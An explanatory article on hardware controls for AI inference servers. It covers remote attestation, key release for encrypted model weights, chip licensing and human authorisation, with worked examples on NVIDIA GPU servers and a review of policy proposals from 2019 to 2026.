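# Hardware controls on AI inference servers: attestation, licensing and human authorisation

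## What it means for an AI server to accept only authorised work

An inference server is a computer that runs a trained AI model to answer requests. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a server, usually in a data centre, converts the text into numbers, runs them through the model and sends back the result. The server will normally run any model its operator loads, but hardware controls can make some of its work depend on somebody's permission. These controls are features of the chips and of the code built into them. Companies already use a few to protect their own models from theft, and policy researchers have proposed others to keep powerful AI from smugglers, criminals or rival states.

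### What is in the box, and how it starts

A current example is the DGX B300 from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. It holds eight accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, in this case GPUs) with 288 gigabytes of memory each, about 2.3 terabytes in all. Two ordinary Intel processors run the operating system and hand work to the accelerators. Network cards connect the machine to its neighbours and to storage. A small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, has its own network socket and lets an administrator manage the server remotely. The server weighs 168 kilograms and draws 14.5 kilowatts. An NVIDIA reference design for servers of the same class also lists a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip used in start-up checks.

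The software comes in layers. Firmware, the low-level code stored in the chips, runs first. The operating system, the accelerator drivers and the serving software run on top of it. The serving software receives requests and feeds them to the model. The model is mostly a very large file of weights, the numbers learned in training. Weights are data, not a program, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware.

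When the DGX B300 receives power, the management controller starts and the light on the front flashes slowly. The light flashes faster while the machine tests itself, then stays on. The operating system starts next, followed by the serving software. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed the six steps in the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM first identifies the hardware and loads its code libraries, then loads the tokenizer, the table that turns text into numbers. It builds the empty structure of the model and copies the weights into the accelerator's memory. Finally, it works out how much memory is left for each conversation and records sequences of GPU operations for quick replay. Startup took about 20 seconds for a model with three billion parameters (individual weights). The time spent copying weights rose linearly with model size,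 reaching nearly five seconds for 16 billion parameters, with the files already in the server's main memory rather than on disk.

The server can take a prompt only after start-up. It processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token, a word or part of a word; *Tangram* (2025) calls this stage "prefill". When the model is ready, the first token arrives in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds, according to *InstantInfer* (2026). From a cold start, start-up accounts for at least 99.6% of the wait.

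So a security check that adds a second when a model loads barely lengthens the start-up, while one that adds a second to every answer would more than double the wait. But loading can happen often. *InstantInfer* lists four ordinary reasons for it: a provider loads models on demand to save hardware, adds copies when traffic surges, reloads after an update and restarts after a crash. A rule that a human must approve every start could therefore interrupt a busy data centre many times a day.

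### Hashes, signatures and protected memory

Almost every scheme for controlling a server combines the same few tools. One is the **hash**, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If one bit of the file changes, the hash becomes completely different, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. When hardware hashes the firmware or software it has loaded, engineers call the result a measurement. A measurement identifies the exact version loaded but doesn't show that the version is safe.

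A **digital signature** relies on two linked keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm who signed it and that the content has not changed since. Secure boot is a common use, in which a chip starts only firmware that carries the right signature. A signed approval from last year still passes this check today, so someone could record it and send it again. A **nonce**, a random number used once, prevents this. The checking party sends a fresh nonce and the reply must include it under the signature, so a recording of an old reply fails.

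Each check depends on an earlier one, and the chain ends at the **root of trust**, a key or piece of fixed code inside the hardware. If a private key at the root leaks, an attacker can forge any report that the hardware was supposed to authenticate.

A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a region of processor and memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, gives it three properties: even the core of the operating system cannot read its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of the code it is running.

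### Three restrictions that people confuse

"Authorised work" can refer to a locked model, hardware with an approved list, or hardware that needs a permit. Vendors and policy writers describe all three in similar language, and the tools overlap, but each restricts different people and different actions.

To prevent theft, the owner of a locked model encrypts its weights and releases the decryption key only to a server that passes attestation. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the program inside the TEE is deliberately a generic loader that can open many different models, because a thief could extract any secret written into the program itself. The server doesn't have to run the locked model and can still run others, because the restriction applies only to the model's weights.

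An approved list restricts what the hardware itself will run. iPhones, for example, will not install unauthorised applications, a case cited in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, would allow only signed code on accelerators with access to protected weights. It notes that commercial chips still fall short of its requirements. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) goes further. Under its "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a processor on the device would enforce rules about the type and size of computation. In the scheme described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), system software would check that models, data and code have required properties, such as acceptable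 results in safety evaluations.

Not all of these proposals restrict which models a server can run. Approved serving software will normally load any weights file the operator gives it, so a rule that requires signed code still lets the operator choose the model unless the code also checks the hash or signature of the weights. A list of approved programs is much easier to picture than a list of approved models, but it restricts the operator less.

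A permit can be tied to a period, an amount of work or a person. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that work like temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a set quantity of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains another. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some chips. The hardware can also require human approval, starting a session only after an authorised person has proved their identity or several keyholders have agreed. These permits do not restrict what the server computes once it is authorised.

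Suppose a thief steals an inference server, erases its drives and loads a capable model that anyone can download for free. A locked model doesn't stop him, because it only keeps the previous owner's weights encrypted, and he doesn't need those. An approved list might stop him if it covers weights, excludes the downloaded model and is checked by hardware that still works after the drives are erased. A permit might also stop him, but the server will keep working until the current licence runs out and the issuer, who has heard about the theft, declines to renew it.

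The ranking depends on the crime. The table is based on the assumptions that nobody defeats the hardware, that the approved list covers model weights, and that any server the thief already owns has no controls.

| Restriction on the victim's model or server | Stolen server, downloaded model | Stolen copy of the weights, thief's own server | Lawful operator, unapproved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | Runs | Does not open | Runs |
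| Approved list | Does not run | Runs | Does not run |
| Permit | Runs until the permit lapses | Runs | Runs while the permit lasts |

The first assumption is a large one, because a thief has physical access to the machine and as much time as he likes. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the threat models behind commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks.

### Who would hold the key

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved something. It doesn't determine who should hold the key, and the possible holders have different concerns.

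The operator of the data centre could sign its own list of approved software to defend against intruders and disloyal staff. If somebody else holds the signing key, the operator has reason to fear interruptions, and O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry that data leaving the chip will expose trade secrets. Model owners fear theft, including by the operator that hosts their models. For the most valuable models, Thiergart and colleagues plan against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts with years to spend and up to $1 billion.

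Chip makers are the obvious choice to install a root of trust, since they build the chip. But they could lose customers if buyers suspect a back door. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the precedent of the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in way for officials to read private data. Chip makers might also benefit. Some customers have bought cheap gaming GPUs in bulk for AI training, in breach of NVIDIA's terms, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware controls could help a company enforce such terms.

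Governments fear losing track of chips after a sale. CNAS recounts one case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Citizens and companies may fear the government, because a regulator that can see what every chip is doing and switch it off could misuse that power. Under a treaty body, each country would suspect the others of running forbidden work in secret. Countries are also unlikely to want a rival to have sole control over licences, and O'Gara and colleagues list licences issued jointly by several parties as a subject for research.

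Who holds the keys also determines who counts as the attacker. Most chip security protects a device's owner or the owner's data. Under a state licence or a treaty, the owner is the potential attacker and has physical possession of the hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) that is secure enough for a hospital renting a server from a cloud company may be far too weak against such an owner.

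### How the idea developed, 2019–2024

The modern discussion goes back to a workshop in April 2019 and the report that came out of it, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The report objected that AI companies were publishing ethical principles which outsiders could not check. It called for "verifiable claims", statements that evidence could support or refute, and looked to hardware as one source of evidence. TEEs were then available on general-purpose chips but not on specialised AI accelerators, so the report urged industry and academia to develop security features for the accelerators too. It singled out one possible guarantee as especially promising, that a model will never leave a particular chip, which is an ancestor of the locked model. The emphasis was on developers using the hardware to prove that they were keeping promises they had chosen to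 make.

By January 2024 the emphasis had moved towards enforcement. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, smuggling followed, and CNAS proposed building the policy into the chips. It kept the older idea, which it called "verification", and added "operating licenses" for chips whose owners had broken export rules or refused a legally required check. A dedicated security module would block a chip without a valid licence. CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years. In the same year Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, divided licensing into a licence, a meter that counts use and a mechanism that throttles the chip. They also proposed grouping chips into fixed sets with little bandwidth to anything outside the set, to make large training clusters harder to assemble.

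Meanwhile, part of the gap from 2020 had closed without a government order, because customers wanted their data kept private. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator supports confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside a TEE.

### From training to inference

Much of the 2024 writing focused on training, the long computation that produces a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual case for governing AI through computing power. Training is detectable because it needs installations that consume a lot of electricity, export controls can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and regulators can base rules on a count of arithmetic operations.

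*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main regulatory thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and Britain's emerging non-statutory code uses similar benchmarks. None of these thresholds imposes duties on inference, which is the running of a model once it has been trained.

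That omission matters more as capability moves to the deployment stage. Ansari gives three reasons for this shift. First, a model can do better by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem, which uses computing power at inference. Second, a modest model becomes a capable agent when developers add tools and memory. Third, compression lets abilities that once needed a data centre run on consumer hardware. As a hypothetical example of the first reason, Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a system that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation for each answer. This creates a loophole, because the extra computation at inference never counts towards a training threshold.

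Inference is also harder to detect from outside than training. At two bytes per parameter, the 2.3 terabytes of accelerator memory in one DGX B300 could hold a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters, with no room for anything else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so a single machine could run many of them. At full power, it uses about 350 kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, an early open model that is small by present standards, took roughly ten times that, according to the figure Ansari quotes. Limits on how many chips may work together could hamper a large training run but would not affect a single server. The remaining option is to control the chip itself.

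Compression, the third of Ansari's reasons, also counts against the whole approach. A model small enough for a laptop never has to run on a controlled server, so Ansari treats local use and freely downloadable weights as limits on what controls at commercial providers can cover. The thief in the example could run a small model without stealing anything, and would need the server only for a large model or for thousands of copies of a small one at once.

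## How a server proves what it is running

In remote attestation, a server sends a signed list of what it is and what it has loaded, and somebody outside checks the list. The model owner who sends the server a decryption key and the official who renews its licence are usually somewhere else, and even opening the case wouldn't show them which firmware is running. They rely on evidence from the hardware rather than the operator's word because the operator may be the person they are worried about.

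### Who sends, who checks, who decides

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives engineers a shared vocabulary for such checks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, so nobody is required to follow it.

The **attester** is the device that produces evidence about itself. The **verifier** compares the evidence with the values it expects and issues a result. The **relying party** uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to send a confidential file. The manufacturer is usually both the **endorser**, which vouches that the device's keys and measuring circuits are genuine, and the **reference value provider**, which publishes the measurements that a correct device should produce.

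The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and can show that same result to any relying party that asks. In the "background-check" model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when a server deals with many relying parties, but each of them has to decide how old a result it will accept.

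### From the factory to a signed report

NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each of its current data-centre GPUs during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host machine never have access to it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so a verifier that trusts NVIDIA can recognise a chip it has never dealt with before.

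Trusting every chip from one maker may be too permissive. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession of a device makes several kinds of attack possible, so a verifier may prefer to accept only particular devices whose keys it has stored, such as those on its own premises. Such a list is of little use to a hospital renting a cloud server, but it would be more useful to a regulator that suspects the server's owners.

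When a server powers on, it first runs code stored in read-only memory. This code is called a root of trust because nothing measures it, so the verifier has to trust its manufacturer. The code computes a hash of the next program, the bootloader, and stores the hash where the bootloader can't change it. It then starts the bootloader, which measures the core of the operating system in the same way before starting it. The order matters because a tampered bootloader could falsify every later measurement, but it can't change its own hash, which was recorded before it ran.

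A server's Trusted Platform Module has little room for a long list, so it folds the measurements into one running value. If R is the value in its register, m is the next measurement and H is the hash function, the update is:

R(new) = H( R(old) followed by m )

The register starts from a known value, and software can change it only by hashing the current value together with a new measurement. After three programs with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, it holds H(H(H(0, m₁), m₂), m₃). Changing any program or the order produces a different final value, and no later program can work out a measurement that would restore the expected one. The server also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from this log, and if the result matches the register, the log is accurate.

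Birkholz and colleagues note that the module relies on another component to supply its measurements, so the verifier must trust that component too.

Measured boot records what starts but, unlike secure boot, doesn't block anything. NVIDIA's GPUs do both. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. Old versions are signed as well as new ones, so the measurement is still needed to show which version is running.

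To get the measurements from the server, the verifier sends a nonce, and the chip signs the nonce and the measurements together. A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes this process for a GPU. The driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns the signed measurements. The verifier then checks that the GPU's certificate traces back to NVIDIA and is still valid, that the signature matches the certificate, and that the measurements match the expected values.

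NVIDIA keeps those expected values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one online service that stores the manifests, another that makes the comparison, and a third that shows whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind a manifest.

Finally, the relying party decides whether to accept the server. It can refuse even if the report is valid, perhaps because the firmware is two years old.

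The check restrains nobody unless something depends on that decision. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs run on a GPU in confidential mode only after attestation succeeds. Release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) describe a less strict rule. The driver accepts no work until a "GPU-Ready" setting is on, but users can turn it on by hand. This is reasonable for a product meant to protect users, since they have no motive to bypass their own protection. It would not stop an owner who wanted to run forbidden work, and such an owner could also leave confidential mode off. Attestation constrains an unwilling owner only when someone else withholds something the owner needs, such as a decryption key or a licence, until the check succeeds.

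### One server, ten chips

In this simplified example, a hosting firm owns a server with one Intel processor, eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators and one network card. (Real servers of this size usually have two processors and several network cards.) A software company wants to run its own model on the server without letting the hosting firm see the weights.

The company's software will run in a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system inside a trusted execution environment. Before launching it, the hosting firm checks the server. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* lists the processor's protected mode, secure boot, memory encryption and GPU firmware among the things to confirm. The company can't rely on these checks, because the hosting firm performs them.

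Intel (2026) documents a joint check that covers a processor and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs:

1. A program in the confidential virtual machine obtains a nonce.
2. It collects a signed statement from the processor about the virtual machine. Through the GPU driver, it also collects a report and a chain of certificates from each accelerator.
3. It sends all nine sets of evidence to Intel's verification service.
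4. Intel's service checks the processor's statement itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service.
5. NVIDIA's service returns a signed result. Intel's service checks the signature and puts the result inside its own signed token.
6. The company, as relying party, reads the token and decides whether to go ahead.

For each accelerator, the token gives the hardware model, the firmware and driver versions, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and whether the nonce and measurements matched. Another field gives a single true-or-false result for all eight accelerators.

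This token doesn't cover the network card, which has its own firmware and needs a separate check. Reference values for that check are available. A page on the IETF wiki shows that NVIDIA's public service lists separate values for GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that NVIDIA acts as the endorser and reference value provider for its networking products, and that customers can build their own verifiers.

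How much the card matters depends on the purpose. If the virtual machine encrypts everything it sends, a tampered card can do little except delay or drop the data. But if a rule forbids the server from joining a large cluster, the card is one of the first things an inspector would want to know about.

A single report from the processor cannot replace all ten reports, because the processor's measurements cover only the software it runs, and each accelerator has its own firmware, memory and key. When the server splits a large model across eight accelerators, each holds part of the weights. One accelerator left in a debugging mode could expose its share even if the other seven passed every test.

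Even if all eight GPU reports are good, a relying party also needs to check the processor's protected software. Intel warns that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment, because that software manages the data and sends it to the GPU. A relying party that checked only the GPUs would not know what program was sending them data.

### Tying the evidence together

Suppose the hosting firm has two of these servers, and one of them contains an altered accelerator. The firm could present eight reports from sound accelerators, seven from that server and one from the other. Every signature would be valid, and the nonce wouldn't reveal the switch, because the other server's accelerator can sign the current nonce too. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between evidence and the thing it describes, so that nobody can substitute a sound machine's evidence for a compromised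 one's.

In the architecture, a machine made of several attesters has a lead attester. Its example is a large network router with cards in slots, where only the main card can communicate with the verifier. The main card collects the other cards' evidence and adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole router.

In the example server, the confidential virtual machine does this job. The driver inside it agrees on a secret session key with the firmware of each accelerator, and then only the chip that took part in the exchange can read what the driver sends. As long as the exchange also authenticates the chip that signed the report, the hosting firm gains nothing from a borrowed report. The company can rely on the driver to make these connections properly only because it has checked the software in the virtual machine. This is why Intel describes the processor's evidence as the basis for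 trust in the GPU.

The problem gets harder with more devices. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, announced a conference talk on the difficulties they had met in this work, including how to bind separate components into a single trusted system so that an attacker can't relay a report from elsewhere or substitute a part.

### When one firmware version differs

If a technician replaces the fifth accelerator with one that has different firmware from the other seven, what the verifier detects depends on how the firmware differs.

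| Firmware on the fifth accelerator | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| An older NVIDIA version, still supported | Measurements match; the version number differs from the other seven |
| A version with no published reference values | The lookup fails, so there is nothing to compare |
| A version that NVIDIA has revoked | The certificate check fails |
| Code that differs from the version it reports | The measurement result is "fail", with the numbers of the entries that differ |

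The older version passes because the verifier looks up reference values by version number, as NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* describes, and so compares old firmware with the values for that same old firmware. A relying party that read only the overall true-or-false field would probably never notice that the firmware is out of date. If the newer version fixed a security flaw, the relying party has to set a minimum version in its own policy.

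An altered version fails, but the error reveals little about what changed. The Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* shows a message that lists the positions of the mismatched measurements. The manifests label many entries with only a number, so an outsider can't tell whether position nine is a security setting or something trivial. The hash doesn't help, because it changes as much for one altered bit as for a complete replacement. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of the Hopper generation by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reports the same lack of public specifications. This hardly matters to a company protecting its own data, since it can refuse the server and try another, but an inspector would need to know what had changed before accusing someone of cheating.

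### What a valid report establishes

When all the checks pass, the relying party knows that the chips hold keys certified by their maker, that they started with known firmware and drivers, and that the answer is fresh. NVIDIA describes the result as cryptographic proof of genuine hardware running authentic NVIDIA firmware. The proof holds only if nobody has extracted a signing key.

Attestation shows what a server was running when it launched. NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The server may then run for weeks. Its GPU firmware can't change without a reset, but the serving software is large and accepts input from strangers. An intruder who exploited a flaw in that software might take control without altering anything the server measured at launch. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes recommend regular attestation. Repeating the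 check would catch a restart with different software, and perhaps a swapped chip, but it could easily miss the intruder because the new report would contain the same launch measurements as the old one.

The standard GPU evidence also doesn't identify the AI model a server is running. Intel's sample token has fields for firmware, drivers and certificates, but none for model weights. Two identical servers could produce the same GPU results, apart from serial numbers and nonces, even if one were running a hospital's diagnostic model and the other a stolen model.

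An approved list of models depends on closing this gap, which engineers can do by adding a layer of measurement. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, a measured operating system can measure an application and add the resulting claims to the evidence. Similarly, the program that loads a model could first hash the weights file and include the hash in the evidence. The verifier would then need reference values for both the loader and the weights, and some assurance that the loader can't swap in another file afterwards undetected.

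Even a report that includes the weights doesn't show whether the model is safe. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit by referring to systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')". If a regulator approves an unsafe model by mistake, attestation will still correctly confirm that the server is running the approved model.

These checks depend heavily on NVIDIA, which vouches for the chip, publishes the expected values and usually makes the comparison as well. Intel offers a version of its service that compares GPU evidence locally, but it still gets its manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA. When NVIDIA's service is unavailable, the ordinary version of Intel's service issues no token, and the nonce may expire during a long delay. A business can try again later. But if a rule required every server to pass before starting, an outage at NVIDIA would stop restarts everywhere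 the rule applied. A government that distrusted NVIDIA or the United States would object to the arrangement even when it worked.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's documents show that by April 2026 confidential computing already worked across multiple GPUs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published that month, Ansari wrote that it did "not yet support multi-GPU workloads", a claim taken from an earlier paper. If that were still true, attested servers couldn't run the largest models, which don't fit on one accelerator and are the ones policymakers care about most.

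The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, at first offered protection for one GPU per virtual machine. By August 2025, NVIDIA had added a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to maintain speed. The switches therefore handle readable data, and attestation covers them as well as the GPUs.

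Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts that traffic. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* explains that customers then don't have to trust the switches, because a tampered switch would expose only encrypted data. Support arrived in stages, which may explain some of the conflicting accounts. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode for up to eight GPUs, while that month's release notes listed support for only one per virtual machine and called the limit temporary. A later general release, documented in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers, supports one or more B200 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security* also lists the B300, with support for up to eight GPUs.

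| Generation | Largest protected unit | Traffic between GPUs in that unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted |

On the container platform, every GPU in the server must be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU workload must use all of them. So a hosting firm can't give one customer five protected GPUs and another customer three in the same server.

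Protection also slows the server modestly. In NVIDIA's own test on a B300 server running a model with 397 billion parameters, throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is towards the better end of that range.

Rubin, the newest generation, moves the boundary from the server to the rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that NVIDIA announced rack-scale confidential computing at the CES trade show. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA now lists the rack as in full production. The published documents give better evidence of encryption across the rack than of a settled way to attest it. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson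 still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

So Ansari's objection no longer holds for an inference server. A customer can have all eight accelerators in a B300 machine attested together, which is enough to run many of the largest models. The objection is stronger for training, Ansari's main concern, because the largest training runs use thousands of accelerators, far more than the 72 in a rack.

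### From one server to a whole data centre

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Onni Aarne, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed extending attestation to an entire data centre. He observed that processors, GPUs and network chips can each already attest to something, but only as a patchwork. He proposed joining these checks into one system and combining them with physical evidence from tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders could view and door controls whose operation outsiders could verify.

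The cameras are there to guard against physical tampering. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to resist, so even a perfect set of chip reports would not rule one out. Footage of an undisturbed server room would make such an attack less likely, but the inspector would have to be sure that the camera was genuine and pointed at the right room.

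Aarne also had larger uses in mind. An operator might prove to a regulator or another country that it was running a particular model with particular safeguards against misuse. It might also prove, without revealing the weights, that a model reasons in text that people can read. A firmware hash would not establish either fact. Approved software inside the protected environment would have to examine the model and sign what it found, and that software would also need attestation.

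He acknowledged that the system doesn't exist. It needs research on the protocols and physical security, as well as precise standards. He thought governments could not mandate these checks or make agreements about them without such standards. A year later, Nertney and Gilson still reported inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

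## Models that open only on approved servers

Attestation restrains an unwilling operator only when someone else withholds something the operator needs. A model's owner can withhold the model through what engineers call key release. The owner encrypts the weights, lets the operator store the encrypted file, and hands over the decryption key only after the operator's server passes attestation.

Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the way to the server, but the accelerators need decrypted weights to run the model. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for AI inference at a useful speed and scale. Because the decrypted weights must be on the server, key release depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) that prevents the operator from accessing them.

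### One request, granted and then refused

In the last section's example, the software company encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key. The second key stays inside a key management service, a system that stores keys and performs only a few permitted operations with them. The hosting firm receives the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key but cannot decrypt either. The software company also gives the key service a policy that lists the measurements of the software the company has approved.

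In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a successful request then goes roughly like this:

1. The hosting firm starts the loader, the program that will open the model, inside the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in the TEE, and the hardware includes the public key in its signed attestation.
3. The loader connects to the key service and sends the attestation and the encrypted data key.
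4. The key service compares the attestation with the policy and finds a match.
5. The key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and starts the model.

The temporary key stops the hosting firm from using another server's valid attestation, because the reply would be encrypted to that server's key and the firm could not read it.

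Suppose the hosting firm installs a newer version of the loader a month later to fix a bug. The first three steps go as before, but the new measurement isn't in the policy, so the key service doesn't send the key. The weights stay encrypted, although the server still works and can run other models. From the measurement alone, the key service can't distinguish a bug fix from sabotage. The software company has to review and approve the new version, so it has a say in when the hosting firm updates.

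Old approvals also have to be withdrawn. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a retired loader turns out to have a security flaw and the policy still lists it, an attacker could deliberately start that version and receive the key in the normal way.

### Where to keep the key

A thief who controls the key service doesn't need an approved server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it.

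The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, because some of these services can already check TEE attestations. But the provider can physically reach the machines that hold the key, and an intruder who took over the model owner's administrator account could rewrite the policy. If the model owner runs the key service on its own machine, the provider loses that access. But the owner then has to secure the service, connect it to the server over an outside network and check attestations correctly, and a mistake in any of these steps could expose the model.

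The third place to keep the key is inside the TEE, where it can be created and never leave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND report on protecting weights effectively requires this for models that must withstand state-sponsored thieves. Such a setup is awkward to build. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service might have to run without interruption to keep its keys.

For particularly risky models, the paper suggests leaving the key service disconnected until a server needs to load the weights. It also recommends logging every decryption so that the owner can trace any illicit ones.

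Everyone also has to trust the loader, which handles the weights and the users' prompts unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties read its source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Without these safeguards, the company that builds the loader could hide code in it that copies out the other party's secrets.

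### How far the designs have been built

In November 2023, before the most detailed design appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the startup Mithril Security released a working demonstration. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes it. A "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower", who runs it on their own machines but isn't trusted with the weights. The custodian receives reliable figures on how much computing the borrower does and keeps an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The demonstration ran on Intel processors, without AI accelerators. Its makers said it might not be deployable as it stood, because of its speed and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

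The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper of June 2025 covers far more of the engineering but is a reference design with no accompanying software. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for confidential inference, describes the paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. In *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (October 2025), the software company Red Hat said it wanted to make the same sequence, attestation first and then the proprietary model, easy for cloud customers.

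OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, said it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). It is an open specification that has not yet reached version 1.0, and it comes with a software kit and a set of tests. The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, including the accepted measurements of the serving software. Both the model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, sign the file.

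The exchange resembles the one above but adds a nonce. The key service must also keep its own record of which manifest it trusts. Otherwise, the operator could submit a manifest that approves his own software and carries valid signatures from someone else.

Siddique ran the public example for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The first request reported the approved measurement, and the program released a key. The second reported a changed measurement, and the program refused because the value was not on the accepted list. The example used synthetic evidence, a placeholder key and no protected hardware, and it did not load a model. Pogorelec notes that the whole demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process. The software's 91 tests all pass, but they use invented processor certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence.

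The public demonstration is good evidence that the decision rule works as written, but it tells us nothing about real chips. The evidence for those comes from OPAQUE itself, which told Pogorelec that it had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

Even when key release works correctly, the key can go to flawed software. Siddique points out that if the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, attestation doesn't remove it.

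### Taking the key back

Once a server has the key, a policy change takes effect only when the server next requests the key. If an owner learns of a theft on Monday, the model might still be answering questions on Friday.

The Weight Custody Manifest requires the server to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the server misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. The operator can't simply remove this rule, because doing so would change the program's measurement. But the program needs a trustworthy clock, and Siddique concedes that a Python program marking itself as stopped doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. Short intervals would limit what a thief could do, but they would also stop an honest operator's model whenever the connection to the key service fails for too long.

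Chip licences, the subject of the next section, also depend on renewal, but a lapsed key stops only one model.

### Servers that users can check

Users can apply the same test to protect their data. The user's device checks the server and withholds the prompt if the check fails.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known example, and *OpenPcc* calls it the current state of the art. It handles requests from Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and records the software's measurements in a public log. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements appear in that log. An ordinary user therefore relies on Apple's hardware and on outside researchers having inspected the software.

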